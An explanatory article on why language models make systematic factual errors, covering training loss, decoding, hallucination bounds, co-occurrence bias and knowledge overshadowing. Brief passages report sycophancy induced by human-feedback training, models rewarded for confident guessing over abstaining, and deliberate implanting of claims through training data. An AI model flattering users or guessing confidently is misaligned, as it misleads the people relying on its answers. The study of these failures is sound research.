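# Systematic factual errors in language models from learned statistical patterns

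## What is a systematic factual error, and what would it mean for statistics alone to cause it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they also produce fluent, confident falsehoods, which researchers usually call hallucinations. Some of these falsehoods change when the user asks again. Others, such as the same wrong country or the same popular myth, recur across conversations. A systematic factual error is a false answer that recurs in this way and leans in a predictable direction.

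A language model picks up most of its facts as a by-product of predicting text, and that process might produce a systematic error that nobody intended. Companies also train their models to behave in chosen ways, so it is reasonable to suspect that someone put such an error there on purpose.

### From training text to a stated fact

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which becomes D/EEP/SEE/K. (Asked in ten separate trials how many Ds the name contains, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Mistakes like that come largely from how the model represents text, and are a separate matter from the facts it has absorbed.) Given a sequence of tokens, the model returns a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a whole passage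 is the product of these steps. For a passage of three tokens, with the upright bar read as "given":

$$\hat{p}(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \hat{p}(x_1) \times \hat{p}(x_2 \mid x_1) \times \hat{p}(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)$$

Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, sets these probabilities. Engineers run the model over a very large body of text, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The quantity the algorithm reduces is the cross-entropy loss, which Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, a set of MIT lecture notes, write out token by token:

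$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Big[-\sum_i \log \hat{p}(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat{p}$ is the model. Suppose a passage reads "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.8 at the last step. That step adds $-\log 0.8$, about 0.22, to the loss. At a probability of 0.15, it would add 1.90. The formula does not depend on whether the passage is true. If the passage had read "born in Paris", training would have raised the probability of "Paris" in the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that pretraining text is not labeled true or false, so the model is trained only on examples of fluent language.

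Suppose that in some context 70% of the training passages continue with "France" and 30% with "Belgium". A model that gives "France" probability $q$ has an average loss of $-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. The model therefore minimises its loss by matching the frequencies in the text, whichever answer is right.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example answers, human preferences or rewards. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) stresses that these later stages update the same weights that encode the model's knowledge, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral core. Training meant only to change the model's tone could therefore, in principle, also change its factual answers.

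The last step is decoding, which turns probabilities into words. Greedy decoding always outputs the most probable token. Sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probability, and a setting called temperature makes those probabilities more or less uneven. If "France" has a probability of 0.7, plain sampling outputs it 70% of the time, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does so about 84% of the time, and greedy decoding always does. A moderate tendency in the text can therefore look like a universal one in the output. Under greedy decoding, getting the same wrong answer to the same prompt a hundred times is no better evidence than getting it once.

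### Scattered errors and errors that lean

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions about people's countries of birth and get 20 wrong. The first model's wrong answers are spread across Brazil, Norway, Kenya and a dozen other countries. The second model answers "France" in 18 of its 20 errors. Both score 80%, but someone who has seen ten of the second model's errors can make a good guess at the eleventh. If wrong answers were spread evenly across 50 countries, France would appear an average of 0.4 times in 20 errors, so chance does not explain 18 appearances.

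Kalai and colleagues describe a clear case of scatter. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts DeepSeek-V3 gave it as "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January.

Accuracy alone does not show whether a model repeats the same wrong answer or changes its answer when a question is presented differently. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) demonstrated this by testing 16 models on multiple-choice questions, each presented in several equivalent forms. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both scored about 35%, and their scores barely changed when the answer options were shuffled. But Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer on about 60% of the questions, compared with 31% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. In one case, Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, for a pregnant patient,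 wherever that option appeared in the list.

Ganesh and colleagues call an answer persistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt yield the same choice at least 80% of the time. By that standard, most errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, were persistent, while errors on Med-HALT were far more random. These tests are all multiple choice, which differs from how people usually use chatbots.

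Persistence on a single question is weaker than a lean, however. Imagine a model that gives a fixed wrong country for each of 20 people, with 20 different countries. Each error repeats perfectly, and together they point nowhere. The same gap appears in the formal measure that Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, borrow from statistics:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

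Hägele and colleagues define bias as the tendency to pick one specific wrong answer, and variance as inconsistency among picks. They generally use at least 30 samples per question. They add up each term over questions, so the model with 20 fixed but unrelated mistakes would come out as biased as the one that keeps naming France. Textbook bias also averages over many retrained models, whereas Hägele and colleagues resample one fixed model. Their measure can show that this model favors a particular wrong answer, but not whether another model trained on the same text would favor it too, which is the question that bears on statistical causes.

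Engineers sometimes define the term by cause instead of pattern. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) reserves "systematic" for errors with a common cause, which a single fix can remove together, and puts hallucinations in a third category that is neither systematic nor random. Defining the term by cause is useful, since a visible lean in the errors suggests a shared cause. But a single category for hallucinations seems too coarse, since the TruthfulQA and Med-HALT results show both persistent and random ones.

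In practice, an investigator would ask the question many times with the temperature above zero, reword it, reorder any options, and check whether the wrong answer persists. A more demanding test is to write down the expected wrong answer before trying new questions of the same type. For example, if a model is biased towards answering "France", it should show the same bias for people the investigator has not yet asked about.

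Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that answers can also vary because a question has several reasonable readings, or because the model has no preference among the options it must choose from. Ambiguity is a problem for questions about birthplaces. "Poland" and "the Russian Empire" are both defensible answers for Marie Curie, so a model that alternates between them has made no error.

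Conversely, samples can agree on a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple filter in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers conflict. The filter reduced wrong answers for all four models they tried, but because it only checks for conflict, it misses any error the model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that all four types of detection method it examined struggled with such repeated errors.

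### What "alone" and "deliberate" mean

Statistics alone caused an error if the model fitted its training text and nobody trained or edited it to change what it outputs about that particular claim. The error still counts if the text was lopsided, outdated or false, if its writers meant to deceive their readers, or if developers chose which websites to collect. Here, "deliberate" means that whoever shapes the training intends to change what the model outputs about a chosen claim.

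Some errors are hard to classify as statistical or deliberate. If a propagandist floods the web with a false story to sway voters and a model later learns it, the model's error is statistical, because the propagandist was targeting voters. If the propagandist writes the pages so that models will repeat them, the error is deliberate, even though the model's developer did nothing unusual. The error is also deliberate if a developer removes documents on one topic in order to change the model's answer. Researchers can also implant a claim by training a model on generated documents that treat it as true, using the ordinary next-token loss, so the mathematics of training can be identical in deliberate and accidental cases.

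### Four sources of the same wrong answer

Return to the model that keeps naming France. It could have acquired that habit in four ways.

The text may be true but unevenly distributed. Perhaps most people with French-sounding names in the training text really were born in France, and the model extends the pattern to Belgians and Swiss. Every sentence it learned from was correct. (Kalai and colleagues prove that even error-free text leaves a pretrained model producing some falsehoods.)

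The training text may also be selective or false. For example, a widely copied directory might list Belgian writers as French. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) coined the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has high likelihood on the training text. One of their examples comes from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack. As Horokh and Rizzo remark, errors copied from mistaken data are the more predictable kind.

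Post-training that aims at style or helpfulness may shift facts by accident. If human raters prefer a crisp answer to "sources disagree", a 70/30 split in the base model could become an unqualified "France". One well-known side effect is sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with the user, which *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* notes is induced by training on human feedback. Side effects can also affect tasks very different from the training material. Graham and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 that had gone through narrow extra training, and the one trained to write insecure code had lost 16 points on a benchmark of school arithmetic.

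The number of false answers a model gives also depends on how readily it answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports nearly equal accuracy for o4-mini (24%) and gpt-5-thinking-mini (22%). But o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. The models differ in many ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to post-training, but it shows that the number of wrong answers can nearly triple with almost no change in the number of right ones. Post-training can also reduce errors, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it does so for common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

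Finally, somebody may have tuned the model on the claim itself, for instance with a few thousand question-and-answer pairs that name France.

Statistics alone cause an error when the model learns it from training text that is uneven, selective or false. The rival explanation is that someone deliberately tuned the model's answers on particular facts. Post-training can also shift these answers by accident, which is a confounder. The chatbots most people use have been through post-training, so an error in one of them is weak evidence about what pretraining does.

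### Why the output does not reveal intent

The sentence "She was born in France" is the same string of tokens whichever of the four sources produced it. Its probability doesn't identify the source either, because very different training can lead a model to the same number. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point about hallucinations in general, that erroneous training data, the pursuit of a reward and failures of generalization can all produce a similar symptom. Seeing the error repeatedly doesn't identify its source, since any of the four would be expected to produce a stable tendency toward the same answer.

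The seahorse emoji is a harmless real example. No such emoji exists, yet GPT-5, Claude and other chatbots have said that it does. duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes two explanations from the blogger Theia Vogel, either of which could account for the wrong answer. Many people wrongly remember the emoji, so the training text may contain their false statements. The models may instead have generalized from the true pattern that many sea animals have emoji.

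When a model is asked why it made an error, its answer is also predicted text. According to heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, Gemini's explanation of the error mentioned discussions on TikTok and Reddit. That explanation may be right, but a model can generate a plausible one from those same discussions without any access to its own training history. A model's description of itself can also be badly wrong. When Graham and colleagues asked the model trained on insecure code how it differed from a standard assistant, one of its answers was that it had been designed to help write romance.

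Researchers therefore have to examine more than the output, and they can use three kinds of test. They can change the training text, retrain, and check whether the error shrinks or reverses relative to a matched control. They can train a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations to see whether these carry information that the stated answer contradicts. Or they can compare versions of the model before and after a training stage to see when the error appeared.

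## Why would a model trained only on true text make errors, and why would they lean one way?

Suppose every sentence in a model's training text is true. A model that only repeated those sentences would never state a falsehood, and neither would a model that answered "I don't know" to every question. Error-free models are therefore possible, so explaining errors requires showing why pretraining does not produce such models.

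In September 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, explained why a model trained only on true text would still make errors. Pretraining scores a model on how well it matches the whole distribution of text, including true statements missing from its training sample. A model that matches well must therefore give some probability to statements it has never seen, and for many facts nothing in the text distinguishes the true statements from the false ones.

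### Using a language model as a classifier

Kalai and colleagues start with a task that looks easier than writing, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. A classifier has to label each statement it is given as valid or as an error. Half of the statements come from the training distribution, which contains only valid text, and the other half are plausible errors chosen uniformly at random.

Nobody needs to build this classifier, because any language model can serve as one. Take the probability that the model gives to a statement, and label the statement valid if that probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. (Each error would have exactly this probability if the model put everything on errors and spread it evenly.) Kalai and colleagues then prove that

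$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a statement sampled from the model is an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of Is-It-Valid statements that the classifier labels wrongly.
- $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of plausible valid statements and plausible errors.
- $\delta$ compares the model with its training text. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does.

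The proof handles the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. An error above the cut-off makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so its share of the model's output is at least twice its share of the test.

Suppose that valid statements below the cut-off make up a share $m$ of the training text. They are then $m/2$ of the test, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. Roughly the same share $m$ of the model's output, within $\delta$, must also be below the cut-off. Very little of this output can be valid, since there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid statements and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest must be errors.

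Suppose 1,000 people appear equally often in the text, and a model has learned their names and the date format but none of their birthdays. It spreads its probability evenly over 365,000 claims, of which 364,000 are false. Each claim gets 1/365,000, just under the cut-off of 1/364,000, so the classifier labels every claim an error and is wrong on half the test. No claim is above the cut-off, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound gives an error rate of at least $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

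### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The term $\delta$ is a weak measure of calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues require a match only at the single cut-off, which even a model that gives every string the same probability achieves.

Suppose the statements above the cut-off make up 60% of the training text but only 50% of the model's output, so $\delta$ is 0.1. Multiplying their probabilities by 1.5 and rescaling all probabilities to sum to one raises their share to 60% and lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the steepness of the loss with respect to this multiplier. A large $\delta$ therefore means that an easy improvement remains, which ordinary training should find.

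Experiments with a related measure support this for base models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled repeated answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were reliably well calibrated. Instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning broke this calibration, as did having the model reason step by step before answering.

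It's less clear which part of post-training worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) raises the possibility that the chat format is responsible, since earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in that format. Whatever the cause, $\delta$ can be large for a chatbot, and the inequality then guarantees little.

### Counting the facts that appear once

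Birthdays suit this theory because no pattern predicts them. Kalai and colleagues represent such "arbitrary facts" by drawing each person's correct answer uniformly at random, independently of everyone else's. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the model's output cannot depend on it, so any date the model gives has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

We can estimate how often such people come up by removing one birthday statement at random from the training text. The remaining text lacks that birthday exactly when the removed statement was the only one about it. The share of birthday statements that appear only once, called the singleton rate, therefore estimates the chance that the next statement concerns a birthday the model has never seen. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear only once, a base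 model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The full statement holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \geq s - \delta - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

$s$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $W$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for birthdays. (If this number varies between questions, $W$ is the smallest.) With a billion examples, the terms in $W$ and $N$ each subtract about half a percentage point, so a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least roughly 19%, minus $\delta$. With 10,000 examples, the term in $N$ alone is 0.9, so at the same singleton rate the bound is negative and tells us nothing about the error rate.

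The errors the bound guarantees fall on birthdays the model never read. The singletons, the birthdays it read once, only indicate how many unread birthdays to expect. The bound would therefore still hold if the model recalled every singleton correctly.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already proved a bound of this type for models that write without a prompt and never abstain. One of its examples is a post about someone eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If half of all such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model will fabricate about half of the ones it writes.

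They also pointed out that the argument gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear repeatedly, or on facts that follow from rules, such as sums. This fits the fact that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since capitals appear constantly in text. But models have often invented references to books and articles, even though authors and publishers usually mention a publication in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggested in 2026 that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The singleton bound also doesn't explain why a model gives the wrong country for a moderately well-known writer if the text mentions the writer's birthplace several times.

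### Tests and criticisms

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by varying how often each fact appeared in training. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 true film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once went from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This slope of one half is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

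The same upward trend appeared in T5 and GPT-2, two older families of language model, after fine-tuning on synthetic biographies. I expect the relationship to be noisier in practice, because this setup is very different from pretraining on the web.

Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated models. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut the hallucination rate of the smallest T5 model by about 40%. In GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. They warn that a model trained this way could become predisposed to produce the repeated facts. It could then make fewer errors, but the remaining ones would lean toward those facts.

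The theorem is about base models. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors survive post-training because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right improves the expected score. Developers who choose between models on such scores therefore favor models that guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that this account names two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive to guess, without separating them empirically.

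Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid errors by giving up calibration. Within Kalai and Vempala's framework, that alone is not enough. A model that gives any probability to statements outside its training text, which Das and Srivastava call innovation, will with high probability produce falsehoods.

Their proof keeps one of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training text. This is reasonable for birthdays and lunches, but not for countries of birth, where some answers are far more common than others. That unevenness can make a model's errors lean one way.

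### The bound has no direction

The theorem sets a minimum error rate but doesn't determine which wrong answers a model gives. To show that their lower bound is close to the best possible, Kalai and colleagues construct a model that memorises every answer in its training text and otherwise guesses evenly among all possible answers. When this model is asked for birthdays it hasn't seen, its errors are spread across the year. A model that answered 1 January for every unknown birthday would be wrong just as often, but all of its errors would be the same date.

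When some answers are more common than others, a model with no information about a person minimises its loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its overall frequency. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports that models do this early in training. The study trained small models, typically with 44 million parameters, on synthetic biographies with attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. The models quickly learned how common each answer was overall. Their performance then stayed for a long time at the level of an ideal model with no information about any individual, before they began to connect answers with names.

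This plateau lasted longer when there were more people. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a model may need several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the answers belong to that person.

If some facts appear far more often than others in the training text, a model might stay in the early state for the rarer ones. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text in which "Brand A shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model can get most of the available improvement in its predictions by connecting "shoes are" with "red" and ignoring the brand.

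They also tested the base model Qwen3-4B on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects. Its answer was correct 13% of the time, but the correct answer was among its leading candidates 32% of the time. So for a fair number of questions, the model had learned something about the right answer but ranked another one higher.

### A worked example

A deliberately simple model with invented numbers shows how this can produce a lean. Suppose a language model combines what it has learned about a person with the general frequency of each answer:

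$$P(\text{country} \mid \text{person}) = \lambda \cdot K(\text{country}) + (1-\lambda) \cdot F(\text{country})$$

$K$ is 1 for the person's true country and 0 for every other. $F$ is the country's share of all birthplace mentions in the training text. The weight $\lambda$ would be near 1 for a famous person and near 0 for someone the text barely mentions. Falling back on general frequencies when specific evidence is thin is known as backing off. (A model could also back off to a narrower group, such as people with similar surnames.)

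Let country A have 70% of the mentions, country B 10%, and ten other countries 2% each. Every mention is true. For a person from B, the two leading answers have probabilities

$$P(A) = 0.7(1-\lambda), \qquad P(B) = \lambda + 0.1(1-\lambda) = 0.1 + 0.9\lambda$$

A is more probable than B when $0.7 - 0.7\lambda > 0.1 + 0.9\lambda$, that is, when $\lambda < 0.375$. At $\lambda = 0.35$, A has a probability of 0.455 and B has 0.415, so greedy decoding always gives A. Sampling would give the correct answer, B, 41.5% of the time. For a person from A, the probability of A is 0.805, so greedy decoding gives the correct answer for everyone from A.

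Suppose we ask the question about each of 1,000 people, 700 from A, 100 from B and 20 from each of the other countries, and that $\lambda = 0.35$ for everyone. The sampling figures are expected values.

| | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 678 |
| Wrong answers | 300 | 322 |
| Wrong answers that name A | 300 | 137 |
| People from A given another country | 0 | 137 |
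| All answers that name A | 1,000 | 700 |

Under sampling, the model wrongly moves 137 people into A and 137 out of it, so A keeps its true share of 70%. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) derives a related result in an economic model of systems competing for an evaluator's approval. In its basic case, false answers from a system that lacks the relevant information have the same overall distribution as true answers. But sampling doesn't remove the lean for a particular person. When the model is wrong about someone from B, it still answers A 78% of the time.

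When country A is the correct answer for 70% of people, greedy decoding answers A for all of them, because it chooses the most probable answer for each person separately. Its errors therefore all favor A. It still makes fewer errors than sampling, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer it.

This example is partly unrealistic because the model gives A a probability of 0.455 only when the person is not from A, and a well-calibrated model would have learned to treat that as evidence against A. But a well-calibrated model can still lean towards A. Suppose the model has picked up a faint association that is five times as common among people from B as among people from A. Since A has seven times as many people, seven people with this association come from A for every five from B. If we ignore the other countries, a perfectly calibrated model gives A a probability of 7/12. Greedy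 decoding then names A for all twelve people, which is the best available guess but is wrong for the five from B.

### What would remove the lean

More exposure to each fact would raise $\lambda$. Under greedy decoding, the model answers A for every person from B at $\lambda = 0.37$ and correctly answers B for all of them at $\lambda = 0.38$. Smaller countries need a higher $\lambda$, and for one with 2% of the mentions it has to exceed about 0.405 before the correct answer ranks first.

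Adding the exposure late in training is less reliable. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on new people quickly damaged what it had stored about the old ones. Liu and colleagues found that further training on facts raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA from 13% to 30% but lowered Llama3-8B's from 24% to 13%.

A model could also abstain, which is why OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable. Suppose the model in the example answers only when its leading answer has a probability above 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.35$, it abstains for people from B and still answers correctly for people from A. At $\lambda = 0.2$, however, it gives A a probability of 0.56 for a person from B, so it still answers A incorrectly. A threshold of 0.7 prevents every false A, because general frequency alone can't raise A's probability above 0.7. But the model then mostly abstains for people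 from B, naming B correctly only when $\lambda$ is above two thirds, while it answers for people from A at any $\lambda$ above zero.

Models also have to abstain when their chance of being right is low, and recent ones have not done this reliably. Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated in the prompt how much credit abstaining would earn. When abstaining earned 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, all four models guessed so often that they would have scored higher by never answering.

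## How do frequent words and popular names displace correct answers?

When a model guesses instead of abstaining, it can favor some answers over others. In the example of countries A and B, this bias came only from how common each country was overall. Real questions also contain names and descriptive words, each of which can raise the probability of answers that often appear near it in the training text.

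### Two pulls on an answer

A model asked who directed a little-known film might name a famous director, because that name follows "directed by" in many sentences about other films. Or it might name the film's producer, who appears in most documents about this film. If $s$ is the subject (the film), $r$ is the relation (being directed by) and $a$ is an answer, the famous director has a high $P(a \mid r)$ and the producer has a high $P(a \mid s)$. Only $P(a \mid s, r)$, which uses both the subject and the relation, identifies the true director.

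As in the earlier example of red and blue shoes, ignoring the subject adds very little to a model's loss when one answer dominates. Suppose the text contains 500 statements with one answer and one statement about another subject with a different answer. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two answers has an average loss of 0.693 per statement. A model that ignores the subject but matches the overall frequencies has a loss of 0.014, so learning to tell the subjects apart can reduce the loss by at most another 0.014. Liu and colleagues argue that models trained on such text can shift from predicting the answer given the subject and relation, $P(a \mid s, r)$, to predicting it from the relation alone, $P(a \mid r)$. In their example, a model names Rome instead of Florence as the capital of Arno, a department of Napoleon's empire.

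### Counting co-occurrence in the training text

Measuring the pull of the subject requires access to the training text. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, therefore tested four open models, three sizes of GPT-Neo and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which all learned from a public collection called the Pile. They gave the models sentences that stopped just before the answer, covering 41 relations. They also counted how many documents in the Pile contained both the subject and each candidate answer. Here are four of GPT-J's errors, with those counts in parentheses:

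| Sentence | Correct answer | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| La Promesse was created in | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |

Kang and Choi call this co-occurrence bias. But the examples don't separate the effect of co-occurrence from that of overall word frequency, because London, Tokyo, France and Google are probably also the more common words.

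In 38% of GPT-J's failures, its answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the correct answer did, so a bias toward frequently co-occurring words accounts for a minority of its errors. The share rose to 95% for the facts whose correct answer co-occurred least with the subject. Part of that rise is built into the measure, since almost any candidate will co-occur with the subject more often than a correct answer that hardly ever does. But the model's answers in this group had an average conditional probability of 0.26 given the subject, compared with 0.01 for the correct answers, and random candidates would be unlikely to score that high.

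Co-occurrence is also a good guide to the truth. When the candidates were limited to suitable answers for each relation, always choosing the one that shares the most documents with the subject gave the right answer for about 60% of the facts, which is about as often as GPT-J was right.

Training the models directly on the facts raised their accuracy but did not remove the bias. The models still had more trouble recalling facts that were rare in the Pile, even when those facts were in the extra training set. Kang and Choi then removed up to half of the extra training examples, starting with those whose subject and answer were most strongly associated. This helped GPT-J learn the rare facts that remained in the set but made little difference to rare facts outside it.

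### Familiar statements and common words

A model can also rely on familiarity even when the question supplies the evidence. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied this using entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice".

McKenna and colleagues took pairs of sentences and replaced the verb phrase in the first with a random one, so that the second should no longer follow. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas". But the second sentence is true, and a model that recognises it may answer that it follows. They call this attestation bias. To estimate whether a statement had appeared in a model's training data, they asked the model whether the statement was true,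 false or unknown.

LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were respectively 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times more likely to report a false entailment when they had identified the second sentence as true. (A manual check found that 9.6% of the altered pairs were real entailments after all, so a few of the apparent errors were correct.)

McKenna and colleagues also found a second bias, related to word frequency. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and entailment often runs from the specific to the general. Someone who sprints also runs, for example, but someone who runs isn't necessarily sprinting. A model can therefore judge fairly well whether one phrase entails another by checking whether the first is rarer, without comparing their meanings. The researchers estimated word frequencies from Google's counts of words in books from 1950 to 2019. The three models were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times more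 likely to report a false entailment when the first phrase was rarer than the second.

LLaMA and PaLM were base models, so post-training can't explain their biases. McKenna and colleagues found the same kind of error in GPT-4. But these ratios compare groups of sentences and don't identify which word in a particular question led the model to its answer.

### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, created training text in which a common answer conflicts with a rare one. In one of their examples, a model was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un, a politician who fits "North Korea" but not "singer". They call this knowledge overshadowing.

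The training text contains two groups of statements that share some tokens and differ in others. In one data set, the shared tokens form a question about where an event took place, and the distinctive tokens describe the event. The correct answer is "Dubai" for five event descriptions and "Istanbul" for one. Overshadowing occurs when the model reads the Istanbul description and answers "Dubai".

Let $Y_a$ be the popular answer, and let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be distinctive tokens from the larger and smaller groups. The relative hallucination rate is

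$$R = \frac{p(Y_a \mid \text{shared tokens}, x_b)}{p(Y_a \mid \text{shared tokens}, x_a)}$$

The ratio is how often the model wrongly gives the popular answer divided by how often it gives that answer correctly. Dividing this way adjusts for models that have not fully learned the popular answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, so that neither meaning nor earlier knowledge could affect the result. They varied three quantities:

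- Relative popularity, $P$, is the number of statements in the larger group divided by the number in the smaller group. It ranged from 2 to 100.
- Relative length, $L$, is the number of shared and distinctive tokens together, divided by the number of distinctive tokens. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has one distinctive token out of seven, so $L$ is 7.
- Model size, $S$, is the number of parameters.

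The rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity. For popularity, the relation is

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. The formulas for length and size have the same form. Raising $P$ from 2 to 4 therefore adds as much to the rate as raising it from 50 to 100. The line cannot continue forever, because the numerator of $R$ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Within the range they tested, the fitted lines predicted the rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average relative error of 8.0%.

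Adding text around a decisive word can weaken its influence on the answer. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, a physics thought experiment that normally starts with a live cat. When the question was short, GPT-4o correctly put the chance of finding the cat alive at 0%. When the question described the box at greater length, still calling the cat dead, GPT-4o answered 50%, which is the answer to the famous version.

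The size of the effect also depends on when in training researchers measure it. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, followed models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters during training on similar random sequences. The relative rate rose to nearly 100% early in training and later fell. At first, the popular statements made up most of the loss, so training mainly improved the model on those. Once the model had learned them, the rare statements made up a growing share of the remaining loss, and the model began to learn those too. Larger models started overshadowing earlier but recovered faster, which complicates the rule that larger models overshadow more.

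This recovery took repeated passes over the same text, and Huang and colleagues found that larger data sets required more passes. A fact that appears only a few times in the pretraining data might therefore remain overshadowed, though their experiment did not test this.

Random sequences are much simpler than real text, where researchers can't easily count every way of expressing a fact. Zhang and colleagues compared some answers from OLMo, an open model, with counts from its public training text. When they asked it who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Albert Einstein. The affirmative version had 11,365 mentions in the text and the negated version had 7,265. Their few examples illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

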